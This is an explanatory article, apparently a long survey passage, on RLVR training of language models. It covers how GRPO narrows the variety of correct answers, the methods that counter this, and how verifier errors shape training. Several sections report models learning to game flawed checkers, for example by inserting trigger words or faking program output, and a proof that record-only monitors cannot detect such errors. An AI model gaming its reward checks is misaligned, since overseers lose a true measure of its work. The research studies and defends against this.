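| Base model (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | 66% | 0.42 | 0.75 | 34.07 |
| Uneven (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 90% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 10.32 |
| Nearly collapsed (0.01, 0.1, 0.89) | 90% | 1.67 | 1.05 | 10.58 |

At α = 0, the untrained base model is closest to p* even though it fails a third of the time, because its proportions among accepted outputs are exactly right. At α = 0.99, it is the furthest from p* by a wide margin. For each of the other two policies, rejected outputs add 10.01 to the total at this setting, while wrong proportions add only 0.31 and 0.57. Optimising at α = 0.99 would therefore put far more weight on removing the last few failures than on keeping every correct answer.

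### The test on Lean proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs. They took 10,000 problems known to be solvable, held out 200 for testing, and sampled 256 attempts at each test problem. Their version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
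| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 173 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 162 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 174 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 176 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 177 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 172 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 163 |

Each problem is worth half a point, so several of these gaps amount to only a few problems. With α = 0.25, the model solved four more problems than the base model. Kruszewski and colleagues report that only three problems became unsolvable, so it must have gained seven. A split of seven to three, or a more uneven one, would occur by chance about a third of the time. The lead of 15 problems over plain GRPO is much harder to attribute to chance, which could explain it only if the two models failed on almost entirely different problems. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a low α avoids GRPO's loss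 of coverage, but weak evidence that it adds coverage the base model lacked.

A strong KL penalty did nearly as well. GRPO with β = 0.1 came within three solved problems of the best α-DPG run and within 1.3 points of its pass@1. Adjusting α in α-DPG also trades coverage against accuracy. At α = 0.96, it seemed to gain coverage with almost no loss of accuracy. Its pass@1 was 69.6%, close to GRPO's, and its pass@256 was 86.0%, with ten more problems solved. But pass@256 was 84.5% at α = 0.95 and 81.5% at α = 0.97, so the result at 0.96 was probably partly luck.

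The proofs became less varied as accuracy rose. Lean proofs cite earlier results, and the entropy of those citations was 4.14 for the base model, 3.87 at α = 0.25 and 2.60 after GRPO. On one test problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined, the GRPO-trained model produced the same proof in all 16 attempts.

They acknowledge that the evidence comes mainly from one task and one base model. They also leave open whether the divergence matters because it changes the path of training or because it changes which policy is best among those the network can represent. To find out, they suggest raising α gradually during a run. If early coverage lasted to the end, the path would be the more likely cause.

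### Putting more weight on hard prompts

Another approach, pass@k training, maximises pass@k instead of the success rate on one try. For a prompt with success rate p, the gradient of 1 − (1−p)^k is

k·(1−p)^(k−1)·∇p.

With k = 8, the factor in front of ∇p is 7.46 at a success rate of 1% and 0.06 at 50%, so a hard prompt counts about 120 times as much as a medium one. But the formula contains only the total success rate p, so it treats all correct answers to a prompt alike. It can preserve variety only indirectly, by training less on prompts that the model already solves.

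Plyusov and colleagues do something similar with F-GRPO, which multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − share of outputs that pass)^γ. With γ = 1, a group in which seven of eight outputs pass has an eighth of its usual effect. For Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight, F-GRPO raised pass@256 on maths from 64.1% to 70.3% without extra sampling, though a KL penalty alone had raised it slightly more.

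In the Lean comparison, the model trained with pass@k solved 175 problems, two more than the base model, and its pass@1 was only 0.6 points higher. Kruszewski and colleagues trained it at half the learning rate of their other runs, with larger groups on fewer prompts, so it may have learned less in the 200 steps.

### Equal shares for correct answers

Replacing the base model with a uniform distribution over a finite set of outputs makes every accepted output equally likely after filtering. Lochab and colleagues argue that this is the better target and give two reasons.

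The first concerns robustness. If conditions change after training and up to s of the m correct answers stop working, the uniform policy still succeeds with probability at least 1 − s/m, and no other policy guarantees as much. In the five-output example, if the most common answer stops working, p* succeeds 56% of the time and the uniform policy 67%.

Their second reason is that the uniform policy maximises expected reward plus a small entropy bonus. Strictly, this holds only as the bonus shrinks to zero. For any positive bonus, the optimum is a tilted distribution with a uniform base, so rejected outputs still have a little probability. With a bonus weight of 0.1 and three of five outputs accepted, the two rejected outputs have a negligible combined probability of 0.003%.

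Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), maximises

log(acceptance rate of π) − τ·KL(u‖π′),

where u is the uniform distribution over accepted outputs, π′ is again the filtered policy, and τ sets the strength of the second term. Nobody can list all the correct outputs, so training works with the accepted ones in each group. It keeps the total advantage that GRPO gives them but divides it differently. A share of 1−τ goes equally to all of them, and a share of τ goes to each in inverse proportion to its probability.

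If three accepted outputs have probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and τ is 0.5, the most likely one gets 24% of the total and the others get 38% each. GRPO would give each a third. When whole solutions differ in probability by a factor of a million or more, as they can, the least likely one gets nearly all of the τ share.

Lochab and colleagues compared UCPO with other methods on five maths benchmarks, without a KL penalty. Each cell gives average pass@1 and pass@64.

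| Starting model | GRPO | Pass@k training | F-GRPO | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 / 74.8 | 35.1 / 77.9 | 39.1 / 77.4 | 39.7 / 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 / 79.7 | 42.7 / 79.9 | 46.7 / 81.2 | 47.6 / 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 / 68.4 | 28.8 / 71.1 | 31.8 / 71.6 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

UCPO gained 3.5 to 4.8 points of pass@64 over GRPO. It matched GRPO's accuracy on both 7B models and lost 2 points on the smallest model. The share of equations unique to one correct solution rose from 0.182 under GRPO to 0.215 under UCPO. Pass@k training increased coverage less than UCPO did and lowered pass@1 by 4.7 to 6.7 points. A simpler method, which adds an entropy bonus to the advantages, came within a point of UCPO's pass@64 on the two 7B models but had lower pass@1. The comparison leaves out the base models, so it doesn't show whether UCPO keeps all the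 correct answers they could produce.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025) had earlier used a more direct correction in *Rewarding the Unlikely*. They compared the probability of accepted proofs before and after GRPO training, using proofs from the run's first 800 training problems. Training had usually raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, but almost never that of the least likely ones. Their remedy ranks the outputs in each group by probability and cuts the reward of accepted outputs by up to 25%, with the largest cut for the most probable. Rejected outputs still get 0. When more than about 86% of a group passes, the most probable correct outputs get less than the average reward, so the update makes them less likely.

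With 32 attempts per problem, the untrained prover solved 7,707 of 9,600 training problems. After one pass through the data with default GRPO, it solved 153 more, and with the unlikeliness reward added, it solved 316 more. He et al. had also raised the KL penalty fivefold, but they found that this alone did not improve coverage much. With the stronger penalty and two update steps per batch, but without the unlikeliness reward, the prover solved 301 more. They explain that the first step pushes the common proofs past the clipping limit, so the second acts mostly on the rare ones. Combining the reward with the extra step gave the best result, 358 more.

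Results elsewhere are mixed. In the Lean comparison by Kruszewski and colleagues, the unlikeliness reward reached 67.7% pass@1 and 86.0% pass@256. It kept most of GRPO's gain in pass@1 and solved one fewer problem than the base model within 256 attempts. On ordinary maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the same reward reached 23.8% pass@1, far below the untrained model's 36.7% (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026, *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*).

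The checkers may explain part of this difference. Lean accepts an improbable proof only if every step is valid, whereas an answer checker also accepts improbable text that happens to end in the right number. In the maths runs, the outputs became less alike in overall meaning while their equations became more repetitive, which is consistent with the model drifting into odd text.

### Replaying what the base model could do

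All these objectives reweight outputs that the policy still samples. Li and colleagues ran 900 simulations with a KL penalty and two equally rewarded methods, which were equally common at the start in some runs. In 832 runs, one method became so rare within 1,000 steps that the average group contained less than one example of it. The rare method recovered over the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those runs.

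One method stores correct solutions before training. It draws 128 outputs per problem from the base model, keeps the correct ones, and selects up to three that differ most in meaning according to an embedding model. During training, it adds a fine-tuning term on these solutions, but only where the policy has become less likely to produce them. A token whose probability has fallen to half its original value gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose probability has not fallen gets 0. A second weight of the same form applies to the solution as a whole. The term therefore discourages the policy from making a stored solution less likely than it was originally, without pushing it to make that solution more likely.

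On six maths benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a pass@1 of 41.2% and a pass@8 of 61.1%, compared with 37.9% and 60.2% after GRPO. Fine-tuning on the stored solutions all the time, without the weights, gave 37.6% and 59.3%. The gain in pass@8 over GRPO comes almost entirely from one small benchmark, AMC, where the method solved two more questions, each worth 2.5 points. About half of the gain in pass@1 also comes from AMC.

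The evidence on forgetting is stronger. Li and colleagues count a correct base-model solution as forgotten if its probability has fallen at least tenfold. After replay, between 0% and 4% of solutions were forgotten, including solutions to questions outside the training set, while far more were forgotten after GRPO. This criterion is strict. A 200-token solution counts as forgotten if its probability drops by about 1.1% per token, so the model may still be able to use the method in a solution it has forgotten.

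A related method, DPH-RL, also uses stored base-model outputs. On problems the base model already solves reliably, it uses a mode-covering divergence to keep the trained model close to those outputs. It applies ordinary reinforcement learning to the rest. Dymetman cites its developers' finding that forward KL, or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, improved both pass@1 and pass@k. In tests by Li and colleagues on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DPH-RL scored slightly above GRPO on pass@1 (38.5%) and below it on pass@8 (58.1%). So far, the case for changing the divergence is stronger in theory and on Lean than on general maths.

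### Which correct answers are worth keeping

For a single prompt, variety among correct answers has no effect on pass@k. A policy that passes half the time solves the problem within four tries 94% of the time, whether its correct answers use one method or a hundred. Variety helps when the goal goes beyond passing the checker on that prompt. A method that is rare on one problem may be the only one that works on another, or a user may need a program that is fast as well as correct.

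In the five-output example, suppose a user draws three accepted outputs, and only one of the three correct answers meets a need the verifier doesn't check. If each answer is equally likely to be the suitable one, the user gets it 70% of the time from the uniform policy, 68% from p*, and 43% from the lopsided policy (after filtering). If the chances instead follow the base model's proportions, the figures are 70%, 73% and 45%. Choosing between p* and the uniform policy matters much less here than avoiding collapse.

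The choice between keeping the base model's proportions and giving correct answers equal shares matters more when there are many answers with very unequal probabilities. The base model's proportions are worth keeping when they carry information that the verifier ignores, such as which facts are plausible or how people normally write code. Equal shares make more sense when searching for solutions to unfamiliar problems where nobody knows which method will work. In that case, the shares should go to distinct methods rather than distinct texts. UCPO's theory treats each answer as a group of solutions with the same strategy, but its training step reweights individual outputs.

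Neither target accounts for the quality of a correct answer. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) address this by training a second model, called a discriminator, to tell human outputs from the policy's. They multiply the checker's verdict by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is human, so a wrong answer still earns 0. If small edits make up 90% of human bug fixes but 20% of the model's, an ideal discriminator gives a small edit 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 0.82. If rewrites make up the other 10% of human fixes and 80% of the model's, a rewrite gets 0.11. A style loses reward as the model overuses it, so this method also works against collapse.

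In tests on 500 faulty Python programs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with ordinary RLVR learned to rewrite programs from scratch, although the prompt prohibited this. The new reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as with RLVR, and kept edits close in size to human fixes. Fine-tuning on the human fixes alone produced small edits but improved accuracy little. For a programmer who has to review each change, the new reward sets a better target than either p* or equal shares, provided good human examples exist.

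When a user takes one answer and has no verifier, first-try accuracy matters most, and plain GRPO does better on Lean (70%) than α-DPG at α = 0.25 (62%). The ranking changes quickly with more attempts, and by 16 attempts the untrained base model had overtaken GRPO on the same problems. A model used in a theorem prover that can check hundreds of candidates should therefore be trained for more coverage at the expense of some accuracy, since a failed attempt uses only computing time.

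Kruszewski and colleagues warn that the same trade-off could be harmful when the verifier enforces a rule about a model's behaviour. At α = 0.25 the verifier rejected 38% of attempts, compared with 28% at α = 0.999. A developer who can run the verifier on every output before release can filter out those failures and keep the variety, but without that filter the extra failures reach users.

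## When the verifier is wrong

The filtered target p* contains whatever the verifier accepts, so the verifier's mistakes become part of it. Suppose the base model's outputs for a prompt divide like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4% | 2% |
| Wrong | 1% | 93% |

The acceptance rate Z is 5%, so filtering multiplies the probability of every accepted output by 20. The target p* is then 80% correct and 20% wrong. The verifier accepts only about 1% of wrong outputs, but the base model produces far more wrong outputs than correct ones. The verifier also rejects a third of the correct outputs. If those outputs all use one method that no accepted output uses, that method has zero probability under p*.

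In general, let s be the share of the base model's outputs that are correct. Let f be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and g the false rejection rate, the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Then

Z = s·(1−g) + (1−s)·f,

and the wrong share of p* is (1−s)·f / Z. The ratio of wrong to correct outputs in p* is

[(1−s)/s] · [f/(1−g)].

The first bracket depends on how hard the prompt is, and the second on the verifier. With the verifier in the example, 1.6% of the outputs in p* are wrong on a prompt that the base model solves half the time, and 61% are wrong on one that it solves 1% of the time. If the base model never solves a prompt, a single false acceptance makes p* entirely wrong. False rejections also raise the share of wrong outputs, because they remove correct ones. Without them, the target in the example would be 14% wrong instead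 of 20%.

Adjusting the KL penalty coefficient β doesn't change the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, because the tilted distribution keeps the base model's relative probabilities for accepted outputs (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026, *Wrong the Same Way*).

This holds for each prompt separately, but the share of accepted outputs that are wrong can still rise across prompts. For example, the base model might solve one prompt half the time and another 1% of the time, with the same verifier checking both. Before training, nearly all accepted outputs come from the easier prompt, and 4.5% of all accepted outputs are wrong. Under p*, every output for both prompts is accepted, and 31% are wrong.

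### How often verifiers err

Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers to questions from four maths datasets. They used GPT-4o's judgements as the reference, after checking 1,000 of them against human judgements. More than 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct, but on average the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers. For example, a rule may fail to treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as equal.

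The false rejection rate was higher for stronger models and reached 22% on the hardest maths dataset. On general science questions, one checker rejected 53% of correct answers.

How often a verifier rejects correct answers depends heavily on how developers configure it. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested verifiers on answers rewritten without changing their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was an error. Four verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Two configurations of one library disagreed on 49.9% of pairs. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answer forms it was supposed to handle. These rates measure sensitivity to form, and they would match error rates in training only if models wrote answers in the same mix of forms.

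Code tests more often err by accepting wrong programs, because a short test suite leaves many inputs unchecked. Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that an 80-fold expansion of HumanEval's tests lowered pass@k by up to 28.9%. They also report that on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the base model's programs that extended tests rejected. But on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong, so the extended tests had also rejected correct programs.

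Real software repairs are also hard to test. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixes to existing software, an automated search found a fix that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. When language models wrote new tests for such repairs, 61.9% of those tests wrongly rejected the reference fix.

Model judges can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. The table gives error rates from Gupta and Joshi's survey for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and for a maths reward model on other data. The last two columns show the results of the formula above for two values of s.

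| Checker | False acceptance | False rejection | Wrong share of p*, s = 50% | Wrong share of p*, s = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 29% | 86% |
| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 3% | 34% |

The last two columns assume that a checker errs equally often on easy and hard prompts, which may be far from true. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge, which worked without reference answers, had a false rejection rate of 0.6% on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% on the hardest quarter.

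These averages are also a poor guide to the worst case. According to the same survey, some judges approved most short outputs that had no real content. The average false acceptance rate for such outputs was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. A judge can look accurate on a test set that contains few such outputs, although training may produce thousands of them.

### Random errors

The simplest errors to analyse are random. A random error depends on whether the output is correct but on nothing else about it, as if the verifier tossed a weighted coin before reporting its verdict. A correct output then earns 1−g on average and a wrong output earns f. The difference is Youden's index,

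J = 1 − f − g,

which is unrelated to the objective J(π). If a policy is correct with probability s, its average reward is f + J·s, so there are three regimes:

- When J is above 0, a more accurate policy earns more, and training improves accuracy.
- When J is 0, every policy earns the same, and the reward gives no direction.
- When J is below 0, a less accurate policy earns more, and training makes the model worse.

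In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this by flipping verdicts at random while training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They used GRPO with groups of 8 and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times. The base model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first try.

| J | False acceptance | False rejection | pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
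| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results closely match the theory. Even a verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs was useful, but lowering J from 0 to −0.1 destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

In the theory, random errors with J above 0 slow training down but don't change where it ends, so training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. The experiment can't confirm this, because every run stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

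The two settings with J = 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false acceptances do more damage than false rejections. The formulas for late training that they cite in support imply the opposite, because wrong outputs disappear more slowly when there are false rejections. The success rate may explain the difference. In large groups, the average GRPO advantage is higher for correct outputs than for wrong ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. On a prompt with a success rate of 12.8%, this gap is 1.56 when all the verifier's errors are false rejections and 0.68 when they are all false acceptances. At a success rate of 90%, the figures are 0.68 and 1.76. False acceptances should therefore do more damage on hard prompts and false rejections on easy ones, and most prompts in this experiment were hard for the model.

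With a KL penalty, verifier noise can lower the optimal success rate as well as slow training. The plain objective becomes f + J·s − β·KL(π‖π₀), which has the same optimum as a clean reward with a penalty weight of β/J. Suppose β = 0.1 and the base model succeeds 10% of the time. With a perfect verifier the optimal success rate is 99.96%, but with J = 0.3 it is only 69%, however long training lasts. At β = 0.001, the same noise has no noticeable effect on the optimum.

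Random errors also affect filtering more than reinforcement learning. In the opening example, 20% of the outputs kept after one round of filtering are wrong, even if the errors are random. Reinforcement learning repeatedly compares the average rewards of correct and wrong outputs, so it can keep removing the wrong ones if J is above 0.

J doesn't measure how errors are spread within a group. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, rewarding the share of unit tests passed. In their main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result for a group of outputs, which negates every advantage in the group. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1−2p times the clean one, so the update still points the right way on average when p is below 0.5.

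Without noise, the validation reward late in training was 0.890. It stayed within 1 point of that at noise rates up to 20%, fell 2 points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. Some of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty. There were only 90 validation problems, and the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Errors in individual outputs lowered the best reward more than errors in whole groups at the same rate. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of 10% of outputs separately, the best reward was 0.864. When they inverted 10% of whole groups, it was 0.891. Separate errors change which outputs in a group look better than others, whereas group errors reverse the entire ranking in some groups and leave it intact in the rest. The comparison uses two runs for separate errors and six for whole groups.

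Tolerance for verifier errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that inverted the rewards for a share of questions. With 40% of questions affected, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% affected, although J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) was still 0.4.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

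Most verifier errors in practice are systematic, meaning they depend on a feature of the output, such as its format or wording. A policy can learn to produce outputs with that feature, so the error rate can rise during training.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied checker errors under controlled conditions. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers, for which an exact checker is easy to write, and added one kind of error at a time to the checker. The table shows pass@1 after separate training runs, measured with the exact checker.

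| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with a certain opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
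| Accepts any output with a certain coding word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The rewards in the last two rows each depend on a single word, but the models learned different habits. Models rewarded for the opening word added it to solutions that were still mostly correct. Once nearly every output passed, the reward gave them little more to learn from, and accuracy levelled off. Models rewarded for the coding word wrote what looked like a program followed by an invented result, so they stopped doing the arithmetic and lost most of their initial ability.

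Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by averaging the advantages that the exact checker would give to all the base model's outputs containing a given phrase. A positive average means that outputs with the phrase tend to be better than others. They then trained a separate model for each of 51 phrases, with a checker that accepted any output containing it. Accuracy levelled off when the phrase had a positive average. Phrases with a negative average caused collapse if they were common in the base model, and had little effect if they were rare. For example, two phrases had nearly equal averages, −0.13 and −0.14. The one that appeared in 12.8% of the base model's outputs led to a final accuracy of 2%, and the one that appeared in 5.9% led to 89%.

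A policy can exploit a checker's error only after sampling an output that triggers it, just as it can learn from a correct answer only after sampling one. One instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the coding word during training, and its results were close to those with an exact checker. A flaw that ruins training for one model can therefore be harmless for another.

The verifier's initial error rate is a poor predictor of how training turns out. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, the results were worse than when they accepted both, even though the range of accepted errors was half as wide. This was probably because training pushed the answers steadily in one direction.

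False rejections were much less harmful in these experiments because the models could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A model can't avoid false rejections this way if the answer key is wrong, because the checker then rejects the correct answer in every form.

Errors that nobody planted can have similar effects. *From Accuracy to Robustness* includes training runs in which a model judge reviewed the answers that a rule checker had rejected. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 55.0% with the rule checker alone and reached 57.3% with an off-the-shelf judge added. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned a judge for the task. This made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the policy learned to exploit it during training, and accuracy peaked at 55.6%.

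Plesner and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they replaced unit tests with model judges. The best validation reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the true reward fell after that peak while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct outputs, so they differed more in how many wrong outputs they accepted.

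*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately weakened checkers and scored every output with an exact one. One weakened checker that leaned towards acceptance lowered the true reward in every repeated run, and another lowered it further.

False acceptances do not always become more common during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a run that used MBPP's incomplete tests, in which the training reward rose by 8.4 points more than accuracy could explain, while accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed. The share of false acceptances did not increase over 800 steps. The errors were specific to each task, so the model could not learn a single habit that would let it pass all the tests.

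### When accepted errors spread

If training reached p*, wrong outputs would make up the same share of accepted outputs as they do in the base model. In the sums experiment, accuracy fell much further than this. If 10% of Qwen's wrong outputs had contained the coding word before training, p* would still be about 72% correct, but the trained model was correct only 0.6% of the time. Training must therefore have shifted the proportions within the accepted set, as it does when it loses correct answers.

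Li and colleagues examined how this depends on sharing weights across prompts. They trained a very small network on 64 multiplication problems with two-digit answers, which let them calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer but kept the total number of errors constant.

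With GRPO, the share of wrong answers among accepted outputs fell by 10 percentage points when the verifier accepted a different error on each problem, and rose by 66 points when it accepted the same error on all of them. When a verifier accepts a wrong answer on one problem, the update makes that answer more likely on other problems too. Each problem where the verifier rejects the answer makes it less likely. Training therefore suppresses an error accepted on a single problem much more than one accepted on almost all of them. The pattern disappeared when every problem had its own copy of the network.

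The size of the updates also mattered. With another optimiser, the shared error grew clearly only at higher learning rates, and at the highest rates even errors specific to one problem grew. The network had only about 100,000 parameters, and Li and colleagues planted the errors during earlier training, so it is still a hypothesis that the mechanism explains results in large language models.

A KL penalty kept the share of wrong answers close to the base model's, which made results worse when training without the penalty would have reduced that share. For errors specific to one problem, a penalty of β = 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

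Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when a rising reward goes together with falling correctness. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct output. Let A be the probability that the policy's output passes and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The policy is then correct with probability A·(1−q), which changes at the rate

(1−q)·A′ − A·q′,

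where the prime marks a rate of change. Correctness falls when A·q′ is greater than (1−q)·A′, that is, when the shift towards wrong outputs outweighs the rise in acceptance. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the wrong share rises from 10% to 40%, the reward improves by 20 points and correctness drops from 54% to 48%.

The next question is what makes q rise. Let d_C, d_E and d_R be the directions in which to change the parameters to raise the log-probability of correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs. When training follows the exact gradient, q rises if

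(d_E − d_C)·(d_C − d_R) + q·‖d_E − d_C‖² > 0.

The first term is positive when a change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct outputs. This could happen if a confident style is more common in correct outputs than in rejected ones, and more common still in accepted errors. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same, so accepted errors can reinforce their own growth.

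In the simplest case, the policy has a separate score for each output. Training then changes the log-ratio of an accepted error to a correct output in proportion to the difference between their probabilities, as it does for two correct outputs. This favours errors that are a single stock response. In the opening example, 4% of outputs are correct and accepted, and 1% are accepted errors. If the 4% is spread evenly over 400 solutions and the 1% is a single phrase, the phrase is 100 times as likely as any one solution, and training increases its lead over each of them.

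Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct outputs, 30% errors that the verifier accepted and 40% outputs that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. If training had preserved the mixture's equal shares of correct outputs and accepted errors, about half would have been correct.

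### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to detect such errors if its only information about which outputs are correct comes from the records of a training run.

Two runs with the same prompts, verifier and random numbers could have the same verdicts even if every accepted output is correct in the first run and some are wrong in the second. The policy would then receive the same updates and produce the same outputs in both runs, so their records would be identical at every step. A monitor that reads only the record must therefore raise an alarm in both runs or in neither, which makes its detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate.

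A similar argument shows that no update based only on the record can reliably correct the verifier's errors. Suppose the verifier accepts a set of outputs, some correct and the rest wrong. If the correct outputs were wrong and the wrong ones correct, the record would be the same, and so would the update. An update that made errors less likely in the first case would therefore make correct outputs less likely in the second.

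These are limits on what a method can guarantee across all possible truths. In practice, monitors usually have other information. A person who reads the outputs, or a model that understands the task, can rule out many of those possibilities. For example, a program that passes its tests by listing the expected results looks suspicious to anyone who knows what the program is for.

An audit directly shows whether an accepted output is correct. A few audits are enough to discover a serious problem. If 20% of accepted outputs are wrong, 14 random audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, while if 1% are wrong, it takes 299 audits to have the same chance.

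Using audits to correct training requires many more audits. Moya and colleagues propose a correction that makes the errors found in audits less likely. This could also make correct outputs less likely, because the same weights produce both, so the method removes the part of the correction that would slow the growth in the probability of acceptance. If the verifier accepts all correct outputs, that probability is the sum of the probabilities of correct outputs and accepted errors, so any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct outputs.

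In the digit task, the correction raised final correctness from 2.2% to 97.2% when every accepted output was audited, and to 95.2% when a quarter were. Auditing a quarter would still take up to 32,000 audits per run in the training on sums described above, which used 128,000 outputs per run. Auditing fewer outputs makes the correction noisier, because each discovered error has to be given more weight.

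The assumption that the verifier never rejects a correct output is a poor fit for answer checkers, whose errors are mostly false rejections. It is more reasonable for incomplete code tests. Without it, the policy's total correctness is the sum of the accepted and the rejected correct outputs, and training can reduce the rejected ones. Suppose that training changes the opening example as follows:

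| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 4% | 5% |
| Correct and rejected | 2% | 0.5% |
| Wrong and accepted | 1% | 0.5% |

Acceptance has risen and accepted errors have halved, but total correctness has fallen from 6% to 5.5%. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, but their guarantee for the correction doesn't cover it. The loss is less serious if the verifier was rejecting ordinary solutions in an unusual format, because the model can write the same solutions in an accepted format. It is more serious if the rejected solutions used a method that the verifier never accepts, because the model may lose that method.

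The proof that the training record can't reveal errors still holds if the verifier sometimes rejects correct outputs, because allowing false rejections only adds possibilities that the record can't distinguish. Auditing accepted outputs can't find false rejections. In the example before training, one in five accepted outputs is wrong, but only one in 48 rejected outputs is correct, so finding a false rejection by random auditing takes about ten times as many audits as finding a false acceptance.

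### Gains from random rewards

If J is 0, training should teach a model nothing about which answers are correct. A widely discussed result appears to contradict this. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

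One possible explanation for the gains from random rewards is that GRPO's clipping favours what the model already tends to do. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, since that would take it above 1, so clipping never stops its increases, but it does stop decreases at 0.72. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, so it would become more likely on balance. Qwen's maths models often reason in a code-like style that works well on maths problems, and strengthening that habit could raise accuracy without any information about the answers.

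Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards led to stable gains. A third explanation is that the gains depend on the strength of the starting model. Its supporters argue that the clipping effect is too small to matter, and they report gains from random rewards in other model families too.

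The dispute is unresolved, partly because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations may also be compatible, since a model that has memorised solutions would benefit from anything that strengthens its existing behaviour. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiment, an uninformative verifier raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, so GRPO does not always produce large gains with such a verifier.

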